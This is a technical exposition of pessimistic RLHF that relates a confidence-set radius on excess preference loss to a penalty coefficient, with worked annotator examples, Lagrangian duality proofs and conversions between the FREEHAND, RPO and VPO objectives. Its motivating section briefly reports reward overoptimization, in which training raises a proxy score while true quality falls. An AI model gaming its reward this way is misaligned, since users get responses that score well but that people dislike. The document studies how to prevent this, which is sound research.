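# Confidence-Set Radius and Penalty Coefficient in Penalized Preference Likelihood

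## Reward confidence sets and likelihood penalties

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers usually fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, to these judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. The scores are estimates from a limited set of comparisons, so a language model trained hard to maximize them can drift toward responses that score well but that people dislike.

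One remedy is to use pessimistic methods, which rate each policy under the least favorable reward function that is plausible given the comparisons. A policy is a rule, such as a language model, that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Theorists define "plausible" in two ways. The first sets a hard limit, the radius ζ, on how much worse a reward function may fit the data than the best-fitting one. The second sets no limit but penalizes poor fit at a fixed rate, the coefficient λ. The radius is more natural for statistical proofs, while the coefficient is far easier to use with a neural network. Papers tend to switch from one to the other in a few lines, although the two do not always give the same answer.

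### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

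The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into probabilities of such choices. If r(x, a) is the reward of response a to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers a to b is

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. For a dataset of N pairs, write aᵢ for the response that the annotator preferred and bᵢ for the other. The negative log-likelihood of the data, or loss for short, is

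L(r) = −Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, aᵢ) − r(xᵢ, bᵢ)).

The maximum-likelihood reward r̂ is the reward function with the smallest loss in some class R, such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent. The excess loss of any other reward function r in R is ΔL(r) = L(r) − L(r̂), which is never negative. If the reward is linear in some features of the response, finding r̂ is a logistic regression on the differences between the features of aᵢ and bᵢ.

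The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that even infinitely many comparisons cannot distinguish two reward functions that induce exactly the same preferences.

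### Errors on poorly covered responses

A uniform shift is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The harm comes from responses that the data barely cover. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset is a single comparison, in which a beat b. The example shows a failure of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Any policy that never outputs b minimizes the DPO loss, so a policy that outputs a half the time and c the other half has the same loss as one that always outputs a.

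The same thing happens with an explicit reward. Suppose four annotators compare a with b, three of them prefer a, and rewards may lie anywhere from 0 to 3. With d = r(a) − r(b), the loss is −3 log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 3/4, or d = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The loss does not depend on the reward of c, so a reward function with r(c) = 3 fits exactly as well as one with r(c) = 0. If the fitted reward r̂ ranks c highest, the policy that maximizes r̂ always outputs c. A real reward model would extrapolate to c from similar responses, perhaps sensibly, but no comparison in the data would correct a bad extrapolation.

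Optimization makes such errors matter more than their number would suggest. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the misspecification "decision-dependent" because training changes which responses the policy produces, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the effect, though with rewards from grading rubrics instead of a Bradley–Terry fit. In its medical run, the proxy score (the one that training maximizes) and the gold score (the stand-in for true quality) rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. In the science run, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the pattern is consistent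 across alignment methods and model sizes, and that it can begin before training has completed one pass over the data.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not improve the policy that is greedy for r̂. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are linear in known features. They showed that r̂ converges to the true reward, but in a norm that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it, so errors in directions with little variation count for little. On some problem instances, the greedy policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation for every sample size n > 1. Under the same coverage assumption, the shortfall of a pessimistic policy shrinks like 1/√n.

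### Pessimism with a hard limit

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea beyond linear rewards with an algorithm called FREEHAND. Its comparisons are between trajectories, whole sequences of states and actions; for a language model, a trajectory can simply be a complete response. Zhu and colleagues had drawn an ellipsoid around the fitted parameters of a linear model. FREEHAND uses the likelihood itself, which is available for any reward class. It keeps every reward function whose summed log-likelihood is within ζ of the best:

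C(ζ) = {r in R : ΔL(r) ≤ ζ}.

This is the confidence set, and the theory chooses ζ large enough for it to contain the true reward with high probability. FREEHAND then returns the policy that solves

max over π of min over r in C(ζ) of g_π(r),

where g_π(r) is the relative value of π: its expected reward under r minus the expected reward of a fixed baseline policy, also under r. One can read this maximin problem as a game. For each policy an adversary picks the member of C(ζ) under which that policy looks worst, and the learner picks the policy whose worst case is best.

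The baseline is needed because comparisons identify only differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could lower the reward of every response by the same amount and leave the likelihood unchanged. The worst-case value would then be minus infinity for every policy in an unbounded reward class, and in a bounded class it would depend on an offset that the data cannot identify. Subtracting the baseline's value cancels the shift. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two trajectories in each pair as the baseline.

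After subtraction, the baseline policy has relative value zero under every reward function, so if the learner can choose it, the maximin value cannot be negative. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline when the true reward lies in C(ζ).

In the example with four annotators, let the baseline output a and b with equal probability, and take ζ = 0.3. The confidence set then contains the reward functions with d between about 0.26 and 2.08, and it places no restriction on r(c). Always outputting a has a worst-case relative value of 0.13, half the smallest d in the set. Always outputting b has a worst-case relative value of −1.04. For c, the worst case sets r(c) = 0 and makes the other two rewards as high as the set allows under their ceiling of 3, which gives −2.87. The pessimistic choice is therefore a. The data contain no evidence against c, but the method rejects it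 because they don't rule out that it is bad. This is a drawback of the method, since it would reject c even if c were the best of the three responses.

### From the limit to a penalty

FREEHAND's maximin step is hard to carry out. Each candidate policy calls for its own minimization over a set of neural networks whose boundary nobody can write down explicitly. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge in their Remark 1 that the step is computationally hard in general, and Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call it intractable for general function classes. The way out that Remark 1 proposes is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device that replaces a constraint with a price for breaking it. In place of forbidding ΔL(r) > ζ, one adds λ(ΔL(r) − ζ) to what the adversary minimizes. For a fixed λ the part −λζ is a constant, and a constant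 has no effect on which r or which π comes out. What remains is the penalized objective:

max over π of min over r in R of [g_π(r) + λΔL(r)].

The adversary may now choose any reward function in the class, but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of excess loss. A small λ penalizes implausible rewards only lightly and makes the method more pessimistic, while a large λ keeps the adversary's choice close to r̂.

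Appendix A of the FREEHAND paper contains this objective, with β as the coefficient and L(r) in place of ΔL(r), which again differs only by a constant. Zhan and colleagues propose solving it by gradient ascent–descent, alternating between policy updates that raise the objective and reward updates that lower it. Each reward update needs only one trajectory from the current policy, one from the baseline and one comparison from the dataset, so the method is practical for large networks. But the formula no longer contains ζ, and the appendix neither gives a rule for choosing β to match it nor proves anything about the resulting policy. It instead cites the empirical success of a similar relaxation in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has access to rewards. Liu and colleagues remark that the sample complexity of this relaxed version is unknown.

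Kang and Oh raise the related objection that, in their analysis, a penalty of ΔL(r) with no multiplier does not guarantee statistical efficiency. Omitting the multiplier fixes the coefficient at 1 in whatever units the loss has. Their algorithm replaces the likelihood penalty with one on the average absolute gap between reward differences under r and under r̂. Its coefficient is also called λ, but it multiplies a different quantity and has no direct conversion to the λ used here.

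### Conversion between published objectives

Two later methods build on the penalized form. Liu and colleagues call theirs Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). It starts from the problem

max over π of min over r of {η[g_π(r) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r)/N}.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training. It does not contain the reward r, so it does not affect the adversary's choice of r for a given policy, but it does affect the choice of policy. RPO multiplies the value by its coefficient η and uses the average loss. Dividing the whole objective by η does not change the solution and gives the summed loss a weight of 1/(ηN).

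Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) proposed VPO in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, with an optimistic version for collecting new data and a pessimistic one for a fixed dataset. The pessimistic version chooses the reward function that minimizes L(r) + αJ*(r), where J*(r) is the highest KL-regularized value that any policy attains under r. VPO allows only reward functions whose average under a fixed calibration policy is zero. A policy's value under such a function equals its value relative to the calibration policy, so the objective has no explicit baseline. Although the minimization over rewards comes first, Mei and colleagues show that, under convexity, the resulting policy also solves a maximin problem with weight 1/α on the summed loss.

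With the KL terms left out, the adversary's problem for a given policy looks like this in the three methods:

| Method | Adversary minimizes | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND, relaxed | g_π(r) + βL(r) | summed | β |
| RPO | ηg_π(r) + L(r)/N | averaged | 1/(ηN) |
| VPO | αg_π(r) + L(r) | summed | 1/α |

β denotes the multiplier in FREEHAND's appendix but the weight of the KL term in the other two papers. In the theorems, RPO's η shrinks like 1/√N as the dataset grows, while VPO's α grows like √N. These rates agree after the conversion, since both make λ proportional to 1/√N.

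Confusing summed and averaged losses changes the effective coefficient by a factor of N, which matters even with four comparisons. For the policy that always outputs a, the adversary minimizes d/2 + λΔL, and the solution satisfies σ(d) = 3/4 − 1/(8λ). With λ = 1, this gives d ≈ 0.51 and an excess loss of 0.14, a mildly pessimistic reward that still ranks a first. Averaging the loss while keeping the coefficient at 1 is equivalent to using λ = 1/4. The solution then moves to d ≈ −1.10, with an excess loss of 2.20, and the worst-case reward ranks b above a, although three of the four annotators preferred a. The UltraFeedback dataset, which Mei and colleagues use in one experiment, has about 61,000 pairs, so the same mistake there changes λ by a factor of about 61,000.

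Kang and Oh restate FREEHAND's confidence set with the average loss but keep the letter ζ, although the same set then needs a radius N times smaller. Similarly, the objective in FREEHAND's own appendix sums the loss over all N comparisons, but its stochastic gradient applies the weight β to one sampled comparison. If the sampling is uniform, that gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of β times the mean loss, so a programmer who copies it gets λ = β/N.

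The two formulations are not necessarily equivalent, even when their units are consistent. Mei and colleagues write that, for a policy π, the penalized problem matches the constrained one at a radius δ(π, α), and conclude that VPO implements pessimism without estimating uncertainty explicitly. Their radius depends on the policy, whereas FREEHAND uses the same radius ζ for every policy. Can a coefficient and a radius select the same worst-case reward for a given policy? If so, do the two maximin problems return the same policy? And does a guarantee for a fixed radius still hold for a fixed coefficient?

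## Matching a radius to a coefficient for one fixed policy

Fix a policy π, and the learner's side of the maximin game falls away. The adversary still has to find the reward function under which π looks worst, and it now faces one of two problems:

- constrained: minimize g_π(r) over the reward functions in R with ΔL(r) ≤ ζ;
- penalized: minimize g_π(r) + λΔL(r) over all of R.

With the policy fixed, the KL terms in RPO and VPO are constants and don't affect the matching. For any reward class R, each coefficient matches some radius. If R is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two reward functions in R is also in R, then each positive radius also matches some coefficient. Both results assume that the minima exist, which they do if, for example, there are finitely many responses and R is closed and bounded.

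### The value curve

The value curve of π records the lowest relative value that the adversary can reach at each radius:

v_π(ζ) = min {g_π(r) : r in R, ΔL(r) ≤ ζ}.

The curve never rises, because a larger radius only gives the adversary more reward functions to choose from. At ζ = 0 its height is g_π(r̂), or the lowest value of g_π among the best-fitting reward functions if several tie.

The minimum of the penalized objective equals the minimum of v_π(ζ) + λζ over ζ ≥ 0. Any reward function r with excess loss ΔL(r) = ζ has g_π(r) ≥ v_π(ζ), so its penalized objective is at least v_π(ζ) + λζ. Conversely, for any ζ ≥ 0, the reward function that attains v_π(ζ) has excess loss at most ζ, so its penalized objective is at most v_π(ζ) + λζ.

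With ζ on the horizontal axis, the line c − λζ has slope −λ and height c at ζ = 0. If we raise this line from far below the curve, then when it first touches, c is the minimum of the penalized problem and the point of contact is at the excess loss of a penalized solution. A steep line touches near ζ = 0, and the point of contact moves right as the line gets shallower.

The example with four annotators, three of whom preferred a to b, gives a concrete curve. Let π always output a, and let the baseline output a and b equally often. The relative value is then d/2, where d = r(a) − r(b).

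| Radius ζ | Worst-case d | v_π(ζ) | Slope of the curve | v_π(ζ) + ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.55 | vertical | 0.55 |
| 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.26 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.13 | −0.67 | 0.43 |
| 2.20 | −1.10 | −0.55 | −0.25 | 1.65 |

The last column is the penalized objective for λ = 1. It is smallest at ζ = 0.14, where the slope of the curve is −1. With a coefficient of 1/4, the minimum is in the bottom row instead.

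### From a coefficient to its implied radius

Let r_λ solve the penalized problem, and call its excess loss ζ_λ = ΔL(r_λ) the implied radius. For any reward function r with ΔL(r) ≤ ζ_λ,

g_π(r) ≥ g_π(r_λ) + λ[ΔL(r_λ) − ΔL(r)] ≥ g_π(r_λ).

We get the first inequality by rearranging the statement that r_λ minimizes the penalized objective. The second holds because λ and the bracketed term are both nonnegative. So no reward function in C(ζ_λ) gives π a lower relative value than r_λ does, and r_λ solves the constrained problem at radius ζ_λ.

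The proof uses no convexity or derivatives. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) proved the general theorem for arbitrary functions on an arbitrary set. Everett studied how to divide scarce resources among competing activities. Here the scarce resource is excess loss, which the adversary uses to lower the policy's value, and λ is the penalty per unit used. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, although it may not find one for the resource limit the user had in mind. A letter published two years later, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, disputed the label because in simple nonconvex problems the method may not yield even a good approximation at the desired limit.

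The theorem also shows that the radius δ(π, α) of Mei and colleagues is the implied radius of λ = 1/α in any class, convex or not, where the minimum exists. Mei and colleagues need convexity elsewhere, to show that VPO's policy and reward form a saddle point, a pair in which changing only the policy or only the reward brings no gain.

A larger coefficient never has a larger implied radius. Take λ₁ < λ₂, with solutions r₁ and r₂. Since each solution is optimal for its own coefficient,

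g_π(r₁) + λ₁ΔL(r₁) ≤ g_π(r₂) + λ₁ΔL(r₂),

g_π(r₂) + λ₂ΔL(r₂) ≤ g_π(r₁) + λ₂ΔL(r₁).

Adding the two lines and canceling the values gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(ΔL(r₁) − ΔL(r₂)) ≥ 0, so r₁ has at least as much excess loss as r₂. This suggests searching for the λ that matches a given radius. In *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) describe the procedure implicit in Everett's work, which is to guess a multiplier, solve the penalized problem, compare the resource use with the target, and guess again. They warn that for many practical problems no multiplier hits the target exactly.

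### From a radius to its multiplier

For a convex class R, a multiplier exists for every ζ above zero. The relative value g_π(r) is linear in r because it is a difference of two expectations. The excess loss is convex in r because −log σ is convex and the loss is a sum of such terms. If r₁ and r₂ are worst-case rewards at radii ζ₁ and ζ₂, then the mixture θr₁ + (1 − θ)r₂ also belongs to R. Its excess loss is at most θζ₁ + (1 − θ)ζ₂, and its relative value is exactly θv_π(ζ₁) + (1 − θ)v_π(ζ₂). The value curve therefore lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points, so it is convex.

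At any interior point of its domain, a convex curve has a line that touches it there and lies nowhere above it. Since the value curve never rises, the slope of such a line at ζ is zero or negative. Call it −λ*. If r_ζ solves the constrained problem, then for every r in R,

g_π(r) + λ*ΔL(r) ≥ v_π(ΔL(r)) + λ*ΔL(r) ≥ v_π(ζ) + λ*ζ ≥ g_π(r_ζ) + λ*ΔL(r_ζ).

So r_ζ also solves the penalized problem with coefficient λ*. Setting r = r_ζ makes every inequality in the chain an equality, and the last one gives λ*(ζ − ΔL(r_ζ)) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either the worst-case reward uses the whole radius, with ΔL(r_ζ) = ζ, or the multiplier λ* is zero.

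The requirement ζ > 0 is Slater's condition, which holds when at least one candidate satisfies the constraint with strict inequality. Here r̂ always does, because its excess loss is zero. The *Convex Optimization* slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel show geometrically that convexity guarantees a supporting line and Slater's condition ensures that the line is not vertical. Other constrained problems in RLHF have no candidate known in advance to satisfy the constraint strictly. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximize the reward of one group subject to a minimum for another. They only have estimates of the second group's reward, so they have to certify Slater's condition from the data by finding a policy whose estimated reward for that group exceeds the minimum by more than its margin of error.

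If the curve has a derivative at ζ, then λ* = −v_π′(ζ), the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the radius grows. The supporting line bounds changes of any size, since v_π(ζ′) ≥ v_π(ζ) − λ*(ζ′ − ζ) for every other radius ζ′. In the example with four annotators, λ* = 0.67 at ζ = 0.3, so raising the radius to 0.4 lowers the worst-case value by at most 0.067. Setting ζ′ = 0 in the inequality shows that λ* is at most [v_π(0) − v_π(ζ)]/ζ, which is 1.40 in this example.

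Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* states that the method works at a given limit if and only if some line touches the value curve there and stays below it everywhere else. In a nonconvex class, the curve may bulge upward, and no such line touches the top of a bulge.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give a proof with the same structure for policies in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They want a language model to express different perspectives on a prompt in roughly prescribed proportions, so they maximize a KL-regularized reward while limiting the KL divergence between the policy's mix of perspectives and the target mix to ε. Their Lemma 1 shows that, for every positive ε small enough that the unconstrained optimum violates the limit, some finite penalty weight gives the same optimal policy as the limit.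 The target mix satisfies the constraint strictly, so Slater's condition supplies a multiplier, which cannot be zero because the unconstrained optimum violates the limit. They also show the converse, that the optimal policy for any penalty weight solves the constrained problem when ε equals the divergence that policy attains. They add that the match depends on the prompt, the reward, the strength of the regularization, the base policy and the target. Their training objective nevertheless uses one weight for all prompts, so the implied tolerance generally varies from prompt to prompt.

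The policy in their lemma is unique because their objective is strictly concave. The worst-case reward here may not be unique, but if the reward class is convex, all solutions of the penalized problem for a given λ > 0 agree on the reward difference in every compared pair, and so have the same excess loss. Suppose two solutions disagreed on some compared pair. The value of their average would equal the mean of their values, but its excess loss would be below the mean of their losses because −log σ is strictly convex. The average would then have a better penalized objective than either solution, which is a contradiction. Solutions can therefore differ only in rewards that the comparisons do not determine.

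### Corners, straight stretches and slack limits

One radius can match many coefficients. Where the value curve has a corner, lines of different slopes touch it at the same point, and each slope gives a different multiplier for that radius.

In one example, the policy always outputs c, the response that no annotator saw, while the baseline again outputs a and b equally often. Every reward lies between 0 and 3. The adversary can set r(c) = 0 and r(a) = 3 without reducing the likelihood, and can then lower the policy's value further by raising r(b). The value curve starts at −2.45 and falls to −3 as d shrinks from 1.10 to 0. At d = 0, where ζ = 0.52, the rewards reach their limits of r(a) = r(b) = 3 and r(c) = 0, so the value cannot fall further. The curve's slope is −1/2 just to the left of that point and zero to the right, so every coefficient from 0 to 1/2 selects this same reward function.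 No coefficient, however large, can raise the worst-case value above −2.45, because the likelihood does not depend on r(c).

When ζ exceeds 0.52, the worst-case reward stays strictly within the limit and the only supporting line is horizontal, so λ* = 0. Everett's original condition required the solution to meet the limit exactly. Brooks and Geoffrion relaxed it so that the solution only has to stay within the limit when the multiplier is zero. They also showed that the relaxed condition is equivalent to the solution and multiplier forming a saddle point.

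When the coefficient is zero, the penalized problem does not depend on the data. This happens for the baseline policy, whose relative value is zero under every reward function, so its value curve is flat and λ* = 0 at every positive radius. With λ = 0, all reward functions in R tie, including those far outside the confidence set, while any positive coefficient selects r̂. The penalized and constrained problems give the same worst-case value for the policy but may return different reward functions.

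At ζ = 0 there is usually no finite multiplier. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from r̂ barely reduces the likelihood but lowers the policy's value at a steady rate. Any finite coefficient therefore leaves some pessimism. Dierking and colleagues find the same at ε = 0, where an exact match to the target generally requires an infinite penalty. Unanimous data are an exception. Suppose a beat b in all ten of their comparisons, the policy outputs a, the baseline outputs b, and the class caps the reward difference at 3. The best fit is at the cap, where the loss is not yet flat, so any coefficient above about 2.1 returns the best fit with no pessimism.

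The opposite irregularity is a straight stretch, where one line touches the curve along a whole interval, so one coefficient fits many radii. With the Bradley–Terry loss and a convex class, this can happen only where the curve is flat. Two worst-case rewards with different excess losses disagree on some compared pair, so the loss of their average is lower than the average of their losses. The curve must therefore bend wherever it falls. Other penalties allow straight stretches. For example, Kang and Oh penalize absolute gaps between reward differences. With a single compared pair, the adversary goes to the edge of the class when their coefficient is below a threshold and stays at r̂ when it is above. At the threshold, every reward difference in between is equally good for the adversary, so no coefficient singles out an intermediate radius.

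### One response pair

A single pair of responses allows exact formulas. Let π always output a and the baseline always output b, so the relative value is t = r(a) − r(b). Annotators compared the two responses n times, and a won k times. The reward function predicts a win rate of p = σ(t) for a.

The derivative of the loss with respect to t is np − k, the predicted number of wins minus the actual number. The penalized adversary minimizes t + λΔL(t). Setting the derivative 1 + λ(np − k) to zero gives

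p = (k − 1/λ)/n.

This is the win rate we would get by counting 1/λ wins for a as losses. A coefficient of 0.1 changes ten wins to losses, whether a won 20 times or 20,000.

A hard limit works differently. For one pair, the excess loss equals n times a KL divergence between two win rates:

ΔL = n·KL(k/n ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The constrained adversary lowers p from k/n until n·KL(k/n ‖ p) = ζ. At ζ = 2, the data are about 7.4 (e²) times less likely under the worst-case reward than under the best fit. The penalized formula then gives the matching multiplier, λ* = 1/(k − np).

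The optimistic counterpart of this rule is a standard tool in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011) rates each option by the highest average q for which the option's number of trials times KL(observed average ‖ q) is at most log t + c log log t, where t now counts the rounds played. The regret theorem sets c = 3, but the paper recommends c = 0 in practice, so even in this simple setting the proof uses a larger radius than the one that works best.

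The table compares three datasets in which *a* won 70% of the comparisons. In the last column, all three use the coefficient that is right for n = 100.

| n | k | p at ζ = 2 | t at ζ = 2 | Wins deleted | λ* | Implied radius of λ = 0.104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.387 | −0.46 | 3.1 | 0.320 | set by the class's bound |
| 100 | 70 | 0.604 | 0.42 | 9.6 | 0.104 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.671 | 0.71 | 29.5 | 0.034 | 0.22 |

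The number of deleted wins grows roughly like the square root of n when the radius is fixed, as sampling error does, but stays at 9.6 when the coefficient is fixed. That is too few for the largest dataset, where the implied radius drops to about a ninth of the intended one. In the smallest dataset, 9.6 is more than the seven wins that a has in total.

The formula for p then gives a negative number, which no reward function can produce. Each unit decrease in t raises the loss by at most k, so with λ = 0.104 and k = 7 the penalty rises by at most 0.73, while the relative value falls by 1. The adversary therefore always gains by lowering t, and the penalized problem has no solution in an unbounded class. In a bounded class, the adversary lowers t to the bound. If the class requires t ≥ −3, the adversary chooses t = −3 and predicts that a wins 4.7% of the time, although a won seven of the ten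 comparisons. The excess loss is then 15.4 instead of 2, and the data are nearly five million times less likely than under the best fit.

The bound also creates a corner in the value curve. Every coefficient up to 0.153 gives t = −3 on the ten comparisons, so lowering the coefficient from 0.15 to 0.01 does not change t. A hard limit does not break down this way. Because n·KL(k/n ‖ p) grows without bound as p approaches zero, any finite radius keeps t finite as long as a has won at least once. At ζ = 2, the limit is just loose enough for the worst-case reward to rank b above a on ten comparisons.

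### Linear rewards

With many responses, the exact calculation has no simple formula, but a quadratic approximation does. Suppose the reward is linear in known features, r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses this form, with features from a fixed encoder, to relate its regularizer to pessimism over a confidence set. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights and u_π the policy's average features minus the baseline's. The policy's value relative to the baseline is then ⟨θ, u_π⟩.

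Near θ̂ the excess loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ (N/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂), with H = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)fᵢfᵢᵀ.

Here fᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and pᵢ is the fitted probability of the annotator's choice. The matrix H is large in directions where the data are informative. A comparison adds a lot to H if the two responses have very different features and pᵢ is close to 1/2.

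The coverage norm measures how far the policy lies from the baseline in units of this information:

s_π = √(u_πᵀH⁻¹u_π).

A policy has a small s_π if it differs from the baseline only in ways that the comparisons tested thoroughly.

Under a hard limit the adversary minimizes a linear function over an ellipsoid, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the solution

θ = θ̂ − √(2ζ/N)·H⁻¹u_π/s_π.

Under a penalty the adversary minimizes a quadratic function, and setting its gradient u_π + λNH(θ − θ̂) to zero gives

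θ = θ̂ − H⁻¹u_π/(λN).

Both solutions move the weights away from θ̂ in the same direction and differ only in how far they go. Equating the two distances gives the conversion:

- the drop in relative value at radius ζ is s_π√(2ζ/N);
- the multiplier is λ* = s_π/√(2Nζ);
- the implied radius of a coefficient λ is s_π²/(2λ²N).

In terms of the coefficient, the relative value drops by s_π²/(λN). The penalty adds back half of this, so the minimum of the penalized objective is g_π(r̂) − s_π²/(2λN). The two formulations therefore have different optimal values even when the coefficient and the radius match and both select the same reward.

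For the single pair with a 70% win rate, H = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and s_π = 2.18. At ζ = 2, the approximation gives multipliers of 0.345, 0.109 and 0.0345 for 10, 100 and 1,000 comparisons. The exact values are 0.320, 0.104 and 0.0339, so the error shrinks from 8% to 2%. The approximation is much less reliable for the coefficient that deleted too many wins. With λ = 0.104 and ten comparisons, the quadratic formula predicts a reward difference of −3.7 and an implied radius of 22, but the exact problem has no solution without a bound. This is because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds the number of wins, while a quadratic penalty keeps getting steeper.

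Theoretical papers often replace the fitted curvature pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with its smallest possible value. Latham and Moharrami assume features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most B, so reward differences are at most 2B and the curvature is at least 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)). This makes their bound valid for any true reward in the class, but more pessimistic. If differences can be as large as 3, the smallest possible curvature is 0.045, compared with the fitted value of 0.21. Using it in the single-pair example would raise s_π from 2.18 to 4.70 and multiply the radius implied by a given coefficient by more than four.

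They also point out that comparisons give no information about directions in which all the feature differences are zero. If u_π has a component in such a direction, H has no inverse and s_π is effectively infinite. The bounds of the class then determine how low the value can go, as they did for response c. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, as Latham and Moharrami allow, keeps the norm finite, but the pessimism in those directions then depends on the size of that addition, not on the data. They also caution that their confidence bound does not automatically carry over to reward networks whose features change during training.

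The quadratic formulas explain why the published coefficients shrink like 1/√N. Substituting VPO's λ = 1/√N into the implied radius cancels N and leaves s_π²/2. In the single-pair example, this gives 2.4, while the exact radius is 2.05 for ten comparisons and 2.16 for a hundred. So this schedule keeps a given policy's radius roughly steady as data of the same kind accumulate, while a constant λ makes it shrink like 1/N.

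The conversion also depends on penalizing the loss itself, not some function of it. Mei and colleagues mention confidence sets defined by distance from the fitted reward instead of by likelihood. If that distance is ρ = √(2ΔL/N), the set is the same ellipsoid in the quadratic approximation, and the worst-case value is g_π(r̂) − s_πρ, which is linear in ρ. A penalty proportional to ρ therefore leaves the adversary at r̂ if its weight is above s_π and sends it to the edge of the class if its weight is below s_π. Penalizing ΔL makes every radius reachable because ΔL grows with the square of the distance. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives a simpler example: the multiplier method fails when minimizing −x subject to √x = 2, but works with the equivalent constraint x² = 16.

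The coefficient that reaches a given radius is proportional to the policy's coverage norm s_π, which is larger for less well-covered policies. If one policy's norm is twice another's, it needs twice the coefficient to reach the same radius. If both policies use the same coefficient, the implied radius is four times as large for the policy with the larger norm.

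## Matching the two when the policy is chosen too

With one penalty coefficient for all policies, a learner judges each policy on its own confidence set, which is small for policies that the data cover well and large for the rest. With a hard limit, it uses the same set for every policy. We therefore can't tell from the results for a fixed policy whether the two methods choose the same policy.

Once the learner chooses the policy, the KL term is no longer a constant. Write

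G(π, r) = g_π(r) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

for the relative value minus the KL penalty, where β = 0 gives FREEHAND's objective. The two games are:

- constrained: max over π of min over r in C(ζ) of G(π, r);
- penalized: max over π of min over r in R of [G(π, r) + λΔL(r)].

If R is convex, every solution of the constrained game at a positive radius also solves the penalized game for some coefficient. Going from a coefficient to a radius requires a saddle point.

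### A radius that depends on the policy

Mei and colleagues argue for the equivalence by rewriting VPO's penalized problem. In the notation used here, with λ = 1/α, their equation equates the policies that maximize

min over r in R of [G(π, r) + λΔL(r)]

with those that maximize

min over r in C(δ(π, α)) of G(π, r),

where δ(π, α) is the implied radius for π. For any given policy, the same reward function solves both minimizations, but only the first minimum includes the penalty λδ(π, α). This term varies from policy to policy, so leaving it out can change which policy comes first. With linear rewards and the quadratic approximation, leaving it out doubles the deduction from the estimated value.

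Even with the missing term restored, the equation would not show that VPO uses a single confidence set. If each policy has its own radius, a mediocre policy can be chosen simply because the other policies are evaluated over much larger sets. VPO still implements pessimism, but this follows from the saddle point in Lemma 1 of the same paper, which gives one radius for all policies.

### From a coefficient to one radius

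Suppose the penalized game has a saddle point (π\*, r\*). Neither side can gain by changing alone, so for every policy π and every r in R,

G(π, r\*) + λΔL(r\*) ≤ G(π\*, r\*) + λΔL(r\*) ≤ G(π\*, r) + λΔL(r).

Let ζ\* = ΔL(r\*) be the excess loss of the selected reward. In the left-hand inequality, the same penalty appears on both sides and cancels, so π\* is the best policy for r\*. The right-hand inequality means that r\* solves the penalized problem for π\*. By the argument for a fixed policy, r\* is then also the worst reward for π\* in C(ζ\*). Together,

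G(π, r\*) ≤ G(π\*, r\*) ≤ G(π\*, r) for every π and every r in C(ζ\*),

so the same pair is a saddle point of the constrained game with radius ζ\*.

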